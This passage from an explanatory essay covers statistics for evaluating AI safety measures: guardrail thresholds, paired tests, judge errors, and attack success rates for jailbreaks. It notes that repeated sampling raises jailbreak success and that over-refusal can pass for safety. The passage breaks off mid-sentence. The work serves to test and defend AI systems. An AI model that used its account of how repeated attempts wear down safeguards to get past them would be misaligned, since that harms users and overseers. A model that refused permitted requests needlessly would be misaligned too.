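A guardrail is a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Evaluators often measure guardrails by F1, which combines the true positive rate (TPR) with precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. They usually flag a case when its score is at least 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, this threshold treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equally bad, which few companies would accept.

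Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of threshold affects F1 for three guardrails on *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, which were trained as guardrails, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model prompted to classify the cases, tended to flag too much at every threshold, and its results hardly changed. A comparison at the usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore understate what the two trained guardrails can do and leave Gemma almost unaffected.

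The peak near 0.1 probably comes from poor calibration. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number harmful. Flagging one more case with probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. In two of the benchmark's three parts, about half of the cases are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67. With calibrated scores, the best threshold on such data would therefore be at least 0.33. The lower peak suggests that the two guardrails' scores are too low, not that missed harms are nine times as bad as false alarms.

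Tasawong and colleagues also looked at cases that annotators had labelled sensitive, meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. All three guardrails often gave these cases extreme scores, so a company that sends cases with middling scores to human reviewers would miss many that most need a person's judgement.

A fixed threshold can also affect the reported size of an improvement. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained LlamaGuard-3 8B further on Taiwanese data and tested it on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts. They used each model's own "safe" or "unsafe" output, which amounts to a fixed threshold. F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.965. The new version caught 125 unsafe prompts instead of 75 and wrongly flagged 1 safe prompt instead of 14, so its net benefit is higher however the two kinds of error are weighted. But the baseline is one of the two models whose F1 peaked at a threshold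 near 0.1 in the Southeast Asian tests. A lower threshold might have raised its F1 here, so part of the 0.289 gain may come from leaving the baseline at its default. Most of the gain is probably real, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.654 to 0.970.

Chu and colleagues also tested a rival guardrail, Qwen3Guard, which labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe gave a better F1 than counting them as safe, but tripled the false positive rate to 0.039. The paper's headline 94.9% reduction in false positives is relative to this stricter setting. Relative to the looser one, the reduction would be closer to 85%.

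Three versions of TWGuard, trained on different mixtures of data, show how little F1 can say about which errors a guardrail makes:

| Training data | Unsafe prompts caught (of 133) | Safe prompts flagged (of 532) | F1 | Caught minus a quarter of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 7% unsafe | 125 | 1 | 0.965 | 124.75 |
| Balanced, with generated examples | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 126.75 |
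| Balanced, without them | 130 | 9 | 0.956 | 127.75 |

With the company's weight of one quarter per false alarm, the version with the lowest F1 ranks first. At the company's prevalence of 1%, the order would reverse. Chu and colleagues prefer the first version because false alarms had caused problems in their own deployments, which is a better reason than a difference of 0.003 in F1. The differences also depend on only a handful of prompts.

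### Setting the threshold in each arm

An addition often changes the scale of the scores, so a score of 0.5 may mean something different in each arm. The evaluator should set each arm's threshold by the same rule and, as with prompts, on data not used in the final comparison. Otherwise, the arm with the noisiest results benefits most.

Setting a threshold takes a lot of data, which must be separate from the test data. Suppose an evaluator aims for a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and has 500 harmless conversations for this purpose. The threshold then depends on the five highest-scoring ones, and the true FPR could easily be from 0.3% to 2%. With 9,900 harmless conversations, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. A report should therefore give the FPR that each arm reached on the test data as well as the target. When there is too little data to set some aside, cross-validation is an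 alternative. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, found in simulations that repeated ten-fold cross-validation was the best way to correct a decision curve for overfitting.

The rule for setting thresholds can determine whether the baseline or the new version performs better. An evaluator can use the same score threshold for both, or set thresholds that give both the same false positive rate or the same number of flagged cases. Using the same score threshold tests ranking and calibration together. This suits a company that will install the new version without adjusting anything, but it can make a classifier with inflated scores look better at catching harm.

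Matching on false positive rate (FPR) and matching on the number flagged always give the same winner if one version's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the two methods can give different winners. Suppose the new version adds a signal that identifies a few blatant harms with near certainty but makes the other scores noisier. At an FPR of 1%, the new version might catch 40 harmful conversations and the old one 35, while at 1,000 conversations flagged, the new version catches 78 and the old one 80. Both comparisons would be correct, and the company should use the one closest to how it will run the system.

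The result can also depend on how long each review takes. If the new version tends to flag longer conversations, which take six minutes to read instead of four, reviewers can read only two-thirds as many in the same time. Comparing the two versions at equal reviewer hours could then favour the old one, even if the new one catches more harm for the same number of reviews.

### Unknown costs, unequal harms and limited reviewers

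Vickers and colleagues argue that any use of a model requires a threshold, in response to the common objection that net benefit is impractical because nobody knows how bad a missed harm really is. If no one can say whether a patient's predicted risk of 40% is high or low, the model can't guide the decision, and there is no point in evaluating its usefulness. A practical way to find a threshold is to ask how many false alarms people would accept to catch one case. In their example, a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. By the same reasoning, a manager who would have staff read up to 50 conversations to find a harmful one has a threshold of 2%.

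People will weigh missed harms against false alarms differently, so the evaluator should choose a range of thresholds in advance and report results across it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only the results from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts as about 2.3 times as bad. The company might choose 1% to 5% for review and 10% to 30% for blocking. It would need the raw scores to draw the curves, because changing the threshold changes which conversations are flagged.

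A more serious objection is that cases differ in severity, but the formula gives every harmful case the same benefit and every harmless case the same penalty. Kerr and colleagues show how a combined curve can mislead when two groups have different stakes. In their example, two models have almost the same net benefit across the whole population, but the first does better in the group with a 40% threshold (0.202 versus 0.143) and the second does better in the group with a 60% threshold (0.191 versus 0.140). They recommend a separate curve for each group.

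When the harms share one threshold, the evaluator can weight them. In the earlier example of severe harms, the new version blocked one fewer severe conversation and 16 more ordinary ones. If a severe harm counts as much as s ordinary ones, the gain at the blocking threshold is 16 − s − 40/4, or 6 − s. The gain is 5 when all harms count equally and zero when a severe harm is six times as bad as an ordinary one. Many people would consider help with a weapon far more than six times as bad as mild harassment. Because one conversation determines whether the gain is positive or negative, the company should test a larger number of severe cases before relying on the overall gain.

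Sometimes the number of available reviewers determines the threshold, rather than the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. Kerr and colleagues recommend plotting how many people a model would flag at each threshold and how many of those are true cases. In their simulated prostate data, a 20% threshold would send about 746 of 1,000 men for biopsy, of whom about 328 have cancer. A hospital that can do only 400 biopsies would need a higher threshold, however it weighs missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies.

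The company's old version sends 970 conversations to review, and the new one sends 1,020. If the team can read only 970, it must drop the 50 with the lowest scores. In a calibrated classifier, about 2% of those are harmful, so the team misses one harmful conversation. With the same amount of reading, the new version then reviews or blocks 84 of the 100 harmful conversations, compared with 80 for the old one. It still blocks 40 more harmless conversations, and extra reviewers would not reduce that number.

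## Comparing the same items with and without the addition

When the baseline and the version with the addition answer the same items, an evaluator can compare their results item by item. This paired design removes much of the noise that comes from some items being harder than others. It is standard in other sciences, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use it for language models.

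Suppose the company also builds a safeguard that screens its chatbot's answers. It sends 500 harmful prompts to the chatbot without the safeguard, then sends the same 500 with it:

| | Harmful with safeguard | Safe with safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without safeguard | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Safe without safeguard | 10 | 430 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The ASR falls from 12.0% to 9.0%, a drop of 3.0 percentage points. To find the standard error, the evaluator assigns each prompt a value d, which is 1 if its answer changed from harmful to safe, −1 if it changed from safe to harmful, and 0 if it stayed the same. The mean of d is 0.030 and its variance is 0.0691, so the standard error is √(0.0691/500), or 1.18 points. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 1.18, or about 0.7 to 5.3 points.

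An evaluator who treated the two runs as separate samples would get a standard error of 1.94 points, an interval of −0.8 to 6.8 and a P of about 0.12. The two standard errors are related by:

SE(paired)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Here SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two arms' rates (1.45 and 1.28 points), and r is the correlation between their results across prompts (0.64). The paired error is smaller when the same prompts are hard for both arms. Two separate samples would need about 1,360 prompts each to be as precise as these 500 pairs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. If r were 0.3 here, the P value for the company's drop would be 0.06. Results from two arms built on the same model will usually be more correlated than results from two different models,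 so pairing is especially useful for measuring an addition.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test ignores the 465 prompts that had the same result in both arms. If the safeguard made no overall difference, each of the 35 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 has a probability of 0.017, which is the exact McNemar P. The result depends on how many flips there were as well as on the totals. All three rows below describe a fall from 60 harmful answers to 45:

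| Turned safe | Turned harmful | 95% interval for the drop (points) | Exact McNemar P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | below 0.001 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 0.017 |
| 45 | 30 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.11 |

A report should therefore give both flip counts. If it gives only the totals, readers can use the standard error of one model's score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two were close on most benchmarks. For the safeguard, this rule of thumb gives 1.45 points, somewhat more than the true 1.18.

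The test also counts every flip equally, which is a problem when some errors are worse than others. For the classifier's blocking decisions, the new signal corrected 58 mistakes and introduced 83, so the classifier with the signal is significantly worse by McNemar's test on all conversations (P = 0.04), even though its net benefit is higher. As with the NRI, the evaluator should analyze harmful and harmless conversations separately. The signal corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 3 among the harmful conversations (P = 0.001), and corrected 40 and introduced 80 among the harmless ones (P < 0.001).

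### Items that come in groups

These calculations assume that the 500 prompts are independent. Suppose they are instead 50 attack templates with ten variants each. Pairing removes the difficulty that a template poses equally to both arms, but the safeguard may detect one template's wording and miss another's, so the differences within a template will still be similar. A common approximation multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the within-group correlation of the paired differences. With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the interval widens to about −0.9 to 6.9. The interval would include zero even with ρ = 0.08.

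Miller's formula for clustered standard errors estimates this effect from the data by adding up the products of the deviations within each group. On Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times the ordinary one for RACE-H, which asks only three or four.

Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school problems from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, resampling whole templates gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from a pilot on other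 questions and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to at least 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software repositories, grouping explained only about 3% of the variance for a typical system, so the number of tasks per group is a poor guide to how much clustering matters. Qiu's results are for single scores, so an evaluator planning a comparison would need ρ for the differences, perhaps from an earlier test of a similar addition.

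Whether to cluster depends on what the comparison is meant to estimate. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a coding agent that gained 4.1 points over its baseline on 128 tasks from 19 repositories. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations when measured against the variation between repeated runs on those tasks, so the new version was very probably better on them. But resampling repositories gave a one-sided P of 0.0405, above the paper's limit of 0.025, so the researchers had not shown that the gain would carry over to other repositories. A company testing a safeguard usually wants to know about attacks it hasn't seen, so it should cluster.

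### Several answers per item

A chatbot can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Miller separates this noise from the variation between prompts. With K answers per prompt in each arm, the variance of the estimated gain is:

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

The first term, ω², is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the arms, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single answer to a fixed prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks the last two terms, but only adding prompts reduces the first term's contribution. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

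Wang found that in paired comparisons on real benchmarks, sampling answers typically adds more noise than sampling questions. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging several answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The evaluator must average each prompt's answers before calculating the standard error. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts give at most 500 independent observations, and treating them as 5,000 would make the interval much too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to 100%. Its average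 score is 67%, but at temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%. This removes the noise within questions, but the evaluator is then measuring a different system from the one people use.

### Small test sets

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated smaller tests and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for one model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. For a single proportion, they recommend the Wilson score interval, which remains sensible when the proportion is near 0% or 100%. It gives 1.1% to 3.6% for the share of the company's prompts that turned harmful.

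For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. A program generates many possible pairs of success rates, each with a correlation between the arms, and weights them by how well they fit the results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates. Their main tests favoured this method because they generated data from its own assumptions, but it generally did no worse than the normal approximation when they changed those assumptions.

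For paired results, the number of flips matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose that, out of 50 prompts, five turn safe and none turn harmful. The normal interval for the drop is 1.7 to 18.3 points, which excludes zero, but the exact McNemar P is 0.06. With fewer than six flips, the exact P can't be below 0.05, however large the test set. If nothing flips, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Even if none of the 50 prompts turn harmful, the true rate could still be up to about 6%.

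### Many comparisons and the number of items needed

The company might also test the safeguard on each of 20 kinds of harm. If the safeguard did nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one P below 0.05. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. A P of 0.017 would pass if it came from the only planned test, but not if it was the lowest of four.

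Choosing the best of several versions inflates the estimated gain, just as choosing the best of several prompts does. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the top scorer among five equally good versions appears 2.4 points better than the baseline on average, and the top scorer among two appears 1.2 points better. The remedy is again to test the chosen version on new items, which takes only one comparison.

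The evaluator should work out how many items that test needs before running it. For results that are either right or wrong, with one answer per item, Miller's formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true gain the evaluator wants to detect, and f is the share of items expected to flip in either direction. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a 5% false positive rate. With f at 7%, as in the safeguard test, detecting a 3-point gain requires about 600 prompts, so the company's 500 were slightly too few. Detecting a 1-point gain requires about 5,500. Without pairing, detecting the 3-point gain would require about 1,640 prompts in each arm.

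In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that the evaluator knows each model's exact expected score on every question, for instance from its answer probabilities. If the evaluator instead samples one answer per question, and the other assumptions stay the same, the number rises to about 3,900.

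### Negative flips as a finding

The 10 prompts whose responses became harmful deserve attention even though responses to 25 others became safe. An attacker who finds one of those 10 can reuse it despite the better average. Users also notice when a task that used to work stops working.

Researchers summarize these cases with the negative flip rate, but define it in two ways. Yan and colleagues, whose definition came first, divide negative flips by all items. Sheng and Lu, who tried to predict which items would flip, divide by the items that the old model got right. The denominators give different rates on the same data:

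| Data | Negative flips | Share of all items | Share of items the baseline got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, 500 harmful prompts | 10 | 2.0% | 2.3% (of 440) |
| Classifier, 100 harmful conversations | 3 | 3.0% | 10.0% (of 30) |

The first rate is the share of the company's test set on which results got worse. The second estimates how likely the new version is to get wrong an item that the old version got right. The two rates differ widely for the classifier because the old version blocked only 30 of the harmful conversations, so there were few correct decisions that the new version could reverse. A report should state which denominator it uses and give the counts.

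*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) showed that negative flips occur even when accuracy doesn't change. The same image classifier was trained twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies that replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%. Copying the old model would bring the negative flip rate to zero without improving anything, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. The paper also proposed a relative rate, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made their mistakes independently. The safeguard's relative rate is 0.25, which means it causes a quarter as many negative flips as independent mistakes would.

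Yan and colleagues then trained new models to stay close to the old model's outputs, especially on images the old model got right. For one classifier, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% while raising the error rate by only 0.2 points. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They trained a small add-on for the new model that steers it towards the old model's predictions when its own are wrong. The add-on reduced negative flips by up to 40%, in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

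### Real regressions and rerun noise

Both of these studies compared one set of predictions from each model. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time, but a language model often doesn't, even at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of the same coding agent under identical conditions gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and for a second agent the figure was 12.7%. Results can be much more stable on simpler tasks. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 tasks that required calling a software tool, and the result varied between runs on only one to four tasks per model.

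Temperature is only one source of the noise. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that web agents' success rates moved by 0.9 to 2.2 points between reruns with a fixed random seed, partly because the web environment had changed. The grader can be unstable too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the share of items whose verdict changed between reruns ranged from 0.13% for one AI judge to 5–10% for another.

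An evaluator can measure this noise by running the unchanged baseline several times. Suppose any two baseline runs of the company's chatbot differ on 20 of the 500 prompts, with 10 turning harmful and 10 turning safe. Reruns alone could then account for all 10 prompts that turned harmful when the safeguard was added, but only 10 of the 25 that turned safe. The paired interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points is still valid because it already includes the noise from sampling answers. But the company can't list the 10 prompts that turned harmful as damage done by the safeguard.

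One pair of reruns isn't enough to measure the noise. In *Exact on Paper*, an audit of methods for serving models faster, Rane (2026) ran an unchanged system three times and found that pairs of runs differed on 25 to 62 of 3,380 graded answers. When Rane used the closest pair as the standard, the test wrongly classified the third run as coming from a changed system. Rane recommends at least three baseline runs. These runs should also cover the same days as the runs with the addition, since a change in the environment could otherwise look like an effect of the addition.

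To find out which individual items changed, the evaluator needs several answers to each. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether one patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to old and new versions of two language models, ten times each, and calculated for every question:

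Index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. By this measure, Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, a net gain of 52 from 560 changes.

For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, Cacioli compared the index with a single run of each version at temperature 0. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change on the index. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the index classified as changed. The paper's abstract gives the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but the 83 are only about 5% of those.

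The index is too lenient to show which flips are real. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in an update. More than half of those questions were always answered correctly or always incorrectly in both versions, so they had no sampling noise and lowered the standard error. For Llama, a change of two answers in ten was enough to count as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by at least that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. The paper also gives conflicting totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591. The Qwen result is more convincing, because half of the questions classified as changed moved by at least nine answers in ten, far more than chance could explain.

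An exact test on each item avoids the shared standard error but needs more data. If the old version gets a question right five times in ten, an improvement reaches P < 0.05 on Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, only if the new version gets it right all ten times. Running every item dozens of times would be expensive, so the evaluator can run each item once with each version and then rerun only those whose result changed.

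The decision should rest on the new runs alone, because the items were chosen by their results in the first runs. A prompt whose answer turned harmful may have received a safe answer by chance in the baseline run, and it will then tend to look worse afterwards whatever the safeguard does. The same kind of selection makes a safeguard look more effective than it is when developers test it only on attacks that worked without it. The company's safeguard appears to cut the ASR by 42% on the 60 prompts that first produced harmful answers, but the cut is 25% on all 500.

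For each of the 10 prompts whose answers turned harmful, the company could collect 20 new answers with the safeguard and 20 without it. If one prompt produced 8 harmful answers with the safeguard and none without it, Fisher's test would give a P of 0.003, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10 prompts. The engineers could then look for the cause of the failure on that prompt.

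## Testing a safety measure

The company's safeguard cut harmful answers from 60 to 45 on 500 harmful prompts. That alone doesn't justify switching it on, since a filter that blocked every answer would cut them to zero. A safeguard report needs the rate of harmful responses with and without the safeguard, and it also needs the costs measured in the same two arms: over-refusal, loss of capability and running cost. Suppose the company also runs both arms on 2,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 benchmark questions:

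| Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 500 harmful prompts | 60 (12.0%) | 45 (9.0%) | −3.0 points | −5.3 to −0.7 |
| Refusals of 2,000 harmless prompts | 40 (2.0%) | 52 (2.6%) | +0.6 points | +0.2 to +1.0 |
| Correct answers to 1,000 benchmark questions | 712 (71.2%) | 708 (70.8%) | −0.4 points | −1.1 to +0.3 |
| Computing cost per answer | 1.00 | 1.08 | +8% | |

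The company can weigh the first two rows against each other once it knows how common harmful requests are. If 1% of conversations are harmful, as in the classifier's test set, and the prompts resemble real use, the safeguard prevents 300 harmful answers per million conversations and causes 5,940 needless refusals. Judged on these two measures alone, the safeguard is worthwhile if a harmful answer is at least 20 times as bad as a needless refusal. Like any gain, these figures apply only to the baseline tested, which was the chatbot with its existing defences.

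A safeguard can add delay as well as computation. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new processor, describes how OpenAI limits both for a safeguard that reasons about requests. Smaller, faster classifiers select what the reasoning model assesses, and OpenAI sometimes runs that model asynchronously so that users don't wait. A check that finishes after the user has read an answer can't stop them from seeing it, so evaluators should report when the safeguard acts.

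### Relative and absolute reductions

If a safety measure lowers the rate of harmful answers from 12% to 9%, an evaluator could report a drop of 3 percentage points or a 25% reduction, which is the drop divided by the starting rate. The evaluator could also report that safe answers rose by 3.4%, from 88% to 91%.

The relative reduction is misleading when the starting rate is tiny or not reported. Falls from 12% to 9% and from 0.04% to 0.03% are both 25% reductions, but among 10,000 harmful conversations the first prevents 300 harmful answers and the second prevents one. The absolute reduction is misleading when readers apply it to a setting with a different starting rate. A drop of three percentage points removes only 6% of harmful answers if the starting rate is 50%, but all of them if it is 3%.

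The attack success rate without a safety measure depends heavily on how the evaluator collected the prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained on synthetic data generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic reports that the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a set of synthetic attacks. Another version cut it from about 14% to 0.5% on a sample of prompts from people paid to break an earlier version. The absolute reductions are 82 and 13.5 points, but the relative reductions are 95% and 96%.

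The starting rates differ so much partly because the researchers removed any synthetic attack that failed against a model with no safety training. They didn't filter the human attackers' prompts this way, and the same model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them. The relative reduction was much more similar across the two tests than the absolute reduction. This may not be true in general, and the two tests used different rules and classifiers. If evaluators publish the rates with and without the safety measure, readers can calculate either reduction.

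Mixing relative and absolute changes is a subtler problem. From the same table, the company could advertise 25% fewer harmful answers with only 0.6 percentage points more refusals, while a critic could report 3 percentage points fewer harmful answers with 30% more refusals. Reports should give benefits and drawbacks on the same scale.

Some announcements give a number for only one side of the trade-off, which isn't enough to judge whether the change was worthwhile. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new classifier blocks one known way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in over 99% of cases. It also states that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but doesn't give a figure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which the system hands a biology request to a less capable model, but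 states only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content. It gives no baseline rate for fallbacks, so the 85% cut could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.02% to 0.003%.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Running both tests on the same model or the same prompts doesn't guarantee either condition.

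Their main example of the first problem is a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for a rival. Huang's team collected one response to each prompt for the rival. For their own method they collected 392, picked the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, and counted the prompt as a success if the judge agreed that the response was harmful. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two figures therefore measure success over different numbers of attempts, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

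Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the attack success rate (ASR). They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered prompts that another team had used to compare 17 attack methods. The other team had reported an ASR of 0.31 with one response per prompt. With 50 responses per prompt, the ASR reached 0.83 in one configuration, close to the 0.88 reported for the best attack method. The 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed, but an attack method that needs 50 attempts should at least outperform sending the unaltered prompt 50 times.

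The number of attempts changes the apparent value of a safeguard too, even when both arms get the same number. Suppose every prompt had a 12% chance of a harmful answer without the company's safeguard and a 9% chance with it:

| Attempts per prompt | Harmful at least once, without | Harmful at least once, with | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 3.0 points | 25% |
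| 10 | 72.1% | 61.1% | 11.1 points | 15% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 0.7 points | 0.7% |

The safeguard removes a quarter of the harm from someone who tries once, but almost none from someone who tries 50 times. The rates would climb more slowly with real prompts than they do here, because real prompts vary and many would stay safe on every attempt. But the company still has to decide which kind of user it wants to stop and choose the number of attempts to match.

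The second condition can fail because of the prompts. The team that wrote the 160 prompts meant each one to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. With a single response to each unaltered prompt, they reported success rates from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model, and from 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found a simpler explanation for such high rates than very unsafe models, which is that answering some of the prompts doesn't violate the policies. For example, one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly not violations.

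Such prompts can make over-refusal look like safety. Suppose 20 of the 60 "harmful" answers from the company's chatbot were harmless replies to harmless questions. A safeguard that refused 15 of those questions and did nothing else would account for the entire drop from 12% to 9% without preventing any harm. Before the test, someone should check each prompt against a written definition of what counts as a harmful answer.

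### Errors by the judge

The judge can also fail. It is usually another language model, which labels each response harmful or safe. Its sensitivity is its TPR for harmful responses, and its specificity is one minus its FPR. Chouldechova and colleagues give the resulting relation, which in these terms is:

Measured ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose the company's true rates are 12% and 9%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90. The last row shows what happens if the judge is slightly worse at recognizing safe answers once the safeguard is on:

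| Arm | True ASR | Specificity | Harmful answers labelled harmful | Safe answers labelled harmful | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguard | 12% | 0.95 | 10.8% | 4.4% | 15.2% |
| With safeguard | 9% | 0.95 | 8.1% | 4.6% | 12.7% |
| With safeguard, less specific judge | 9% | 0.91 | 8.1% | 8.2% | 16.3% |

When the judge makes errors at the same rate in both arms, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.85. The measured fall is then about 2.6 points instead of 3.0, and 17% instead of 25% in relative terms, but it is still a fall. If specificity drops to 0.91 in the safeguarded arm, the real improvement looks like a deterioration. A drop to 0.922 would hide the improvement completely. Because most answers are safe, a small change in the judge's error rate on them can outweigh a large change in the number of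 harmful answers.

A safeguard can easily cause such a change because it alters what the responses look like. It might produce partial answers, warnings, or polite redirections that repeat the request. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one model's distinctive refusals for compliance but rarely made this error with other models. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In one of their examples, two systems each give harmful responses half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

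*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did on average only slightly better than a coin flip on responses to adversarial prompts, which suggests that the errors can be far larger than in the company's example. If a judge decides by coin flip, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the measured difference is zero on average whatever the safeguard does. A judge's accuracy on ordinary harmful and harmless text may therefore be weak evidence of how well it performs in a safeguard test.

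If people have labelled a sample of responses from each arm, the evaluator can turn the formula round and estimate the true rate:

True ASR = (measured ASR − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction needs many labels. With 200 safe answers labelled in each arm, uncertainty about specificity alone adds about 4.5 points either way to the corrected difference, which is more than the effect the company wants to measure. Reducing that to one point would take about 4,000 labels in each arm. A more efficient method is to have people read both responses to every prompt where the judge's label changed, which is 70 responses in the company's case. They should also read a random sample of responses to the other prompts, because the judge may have missed changes there.

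### SafeStart: a speed-up that weakened refusals

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this advice and shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Operators can make these models faster by using fewer experts per token, but they normally check only that accuracy holds up. *SafeStart* also examines whether refusals hold up.

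The researchers gave nine models 472 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, each presented plainly and inside two published jailbreak templates. They ran every request on the original model and on a version that used about two thirds of the usual experts. The main analysis used 21 exact McNemar tests, one for each combination of seven models and three presentations, and adjusted for multiple comparisons. One AI judge provided the main labels and a second provided a check. Two people also labelled 587 responses without knowing which version had produced each one. For two of the models under one template, these included both versions' responses to every request on which the main judge's label differed between versions.

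Under that template, the faster version gave significantly more harmful responses on three models:

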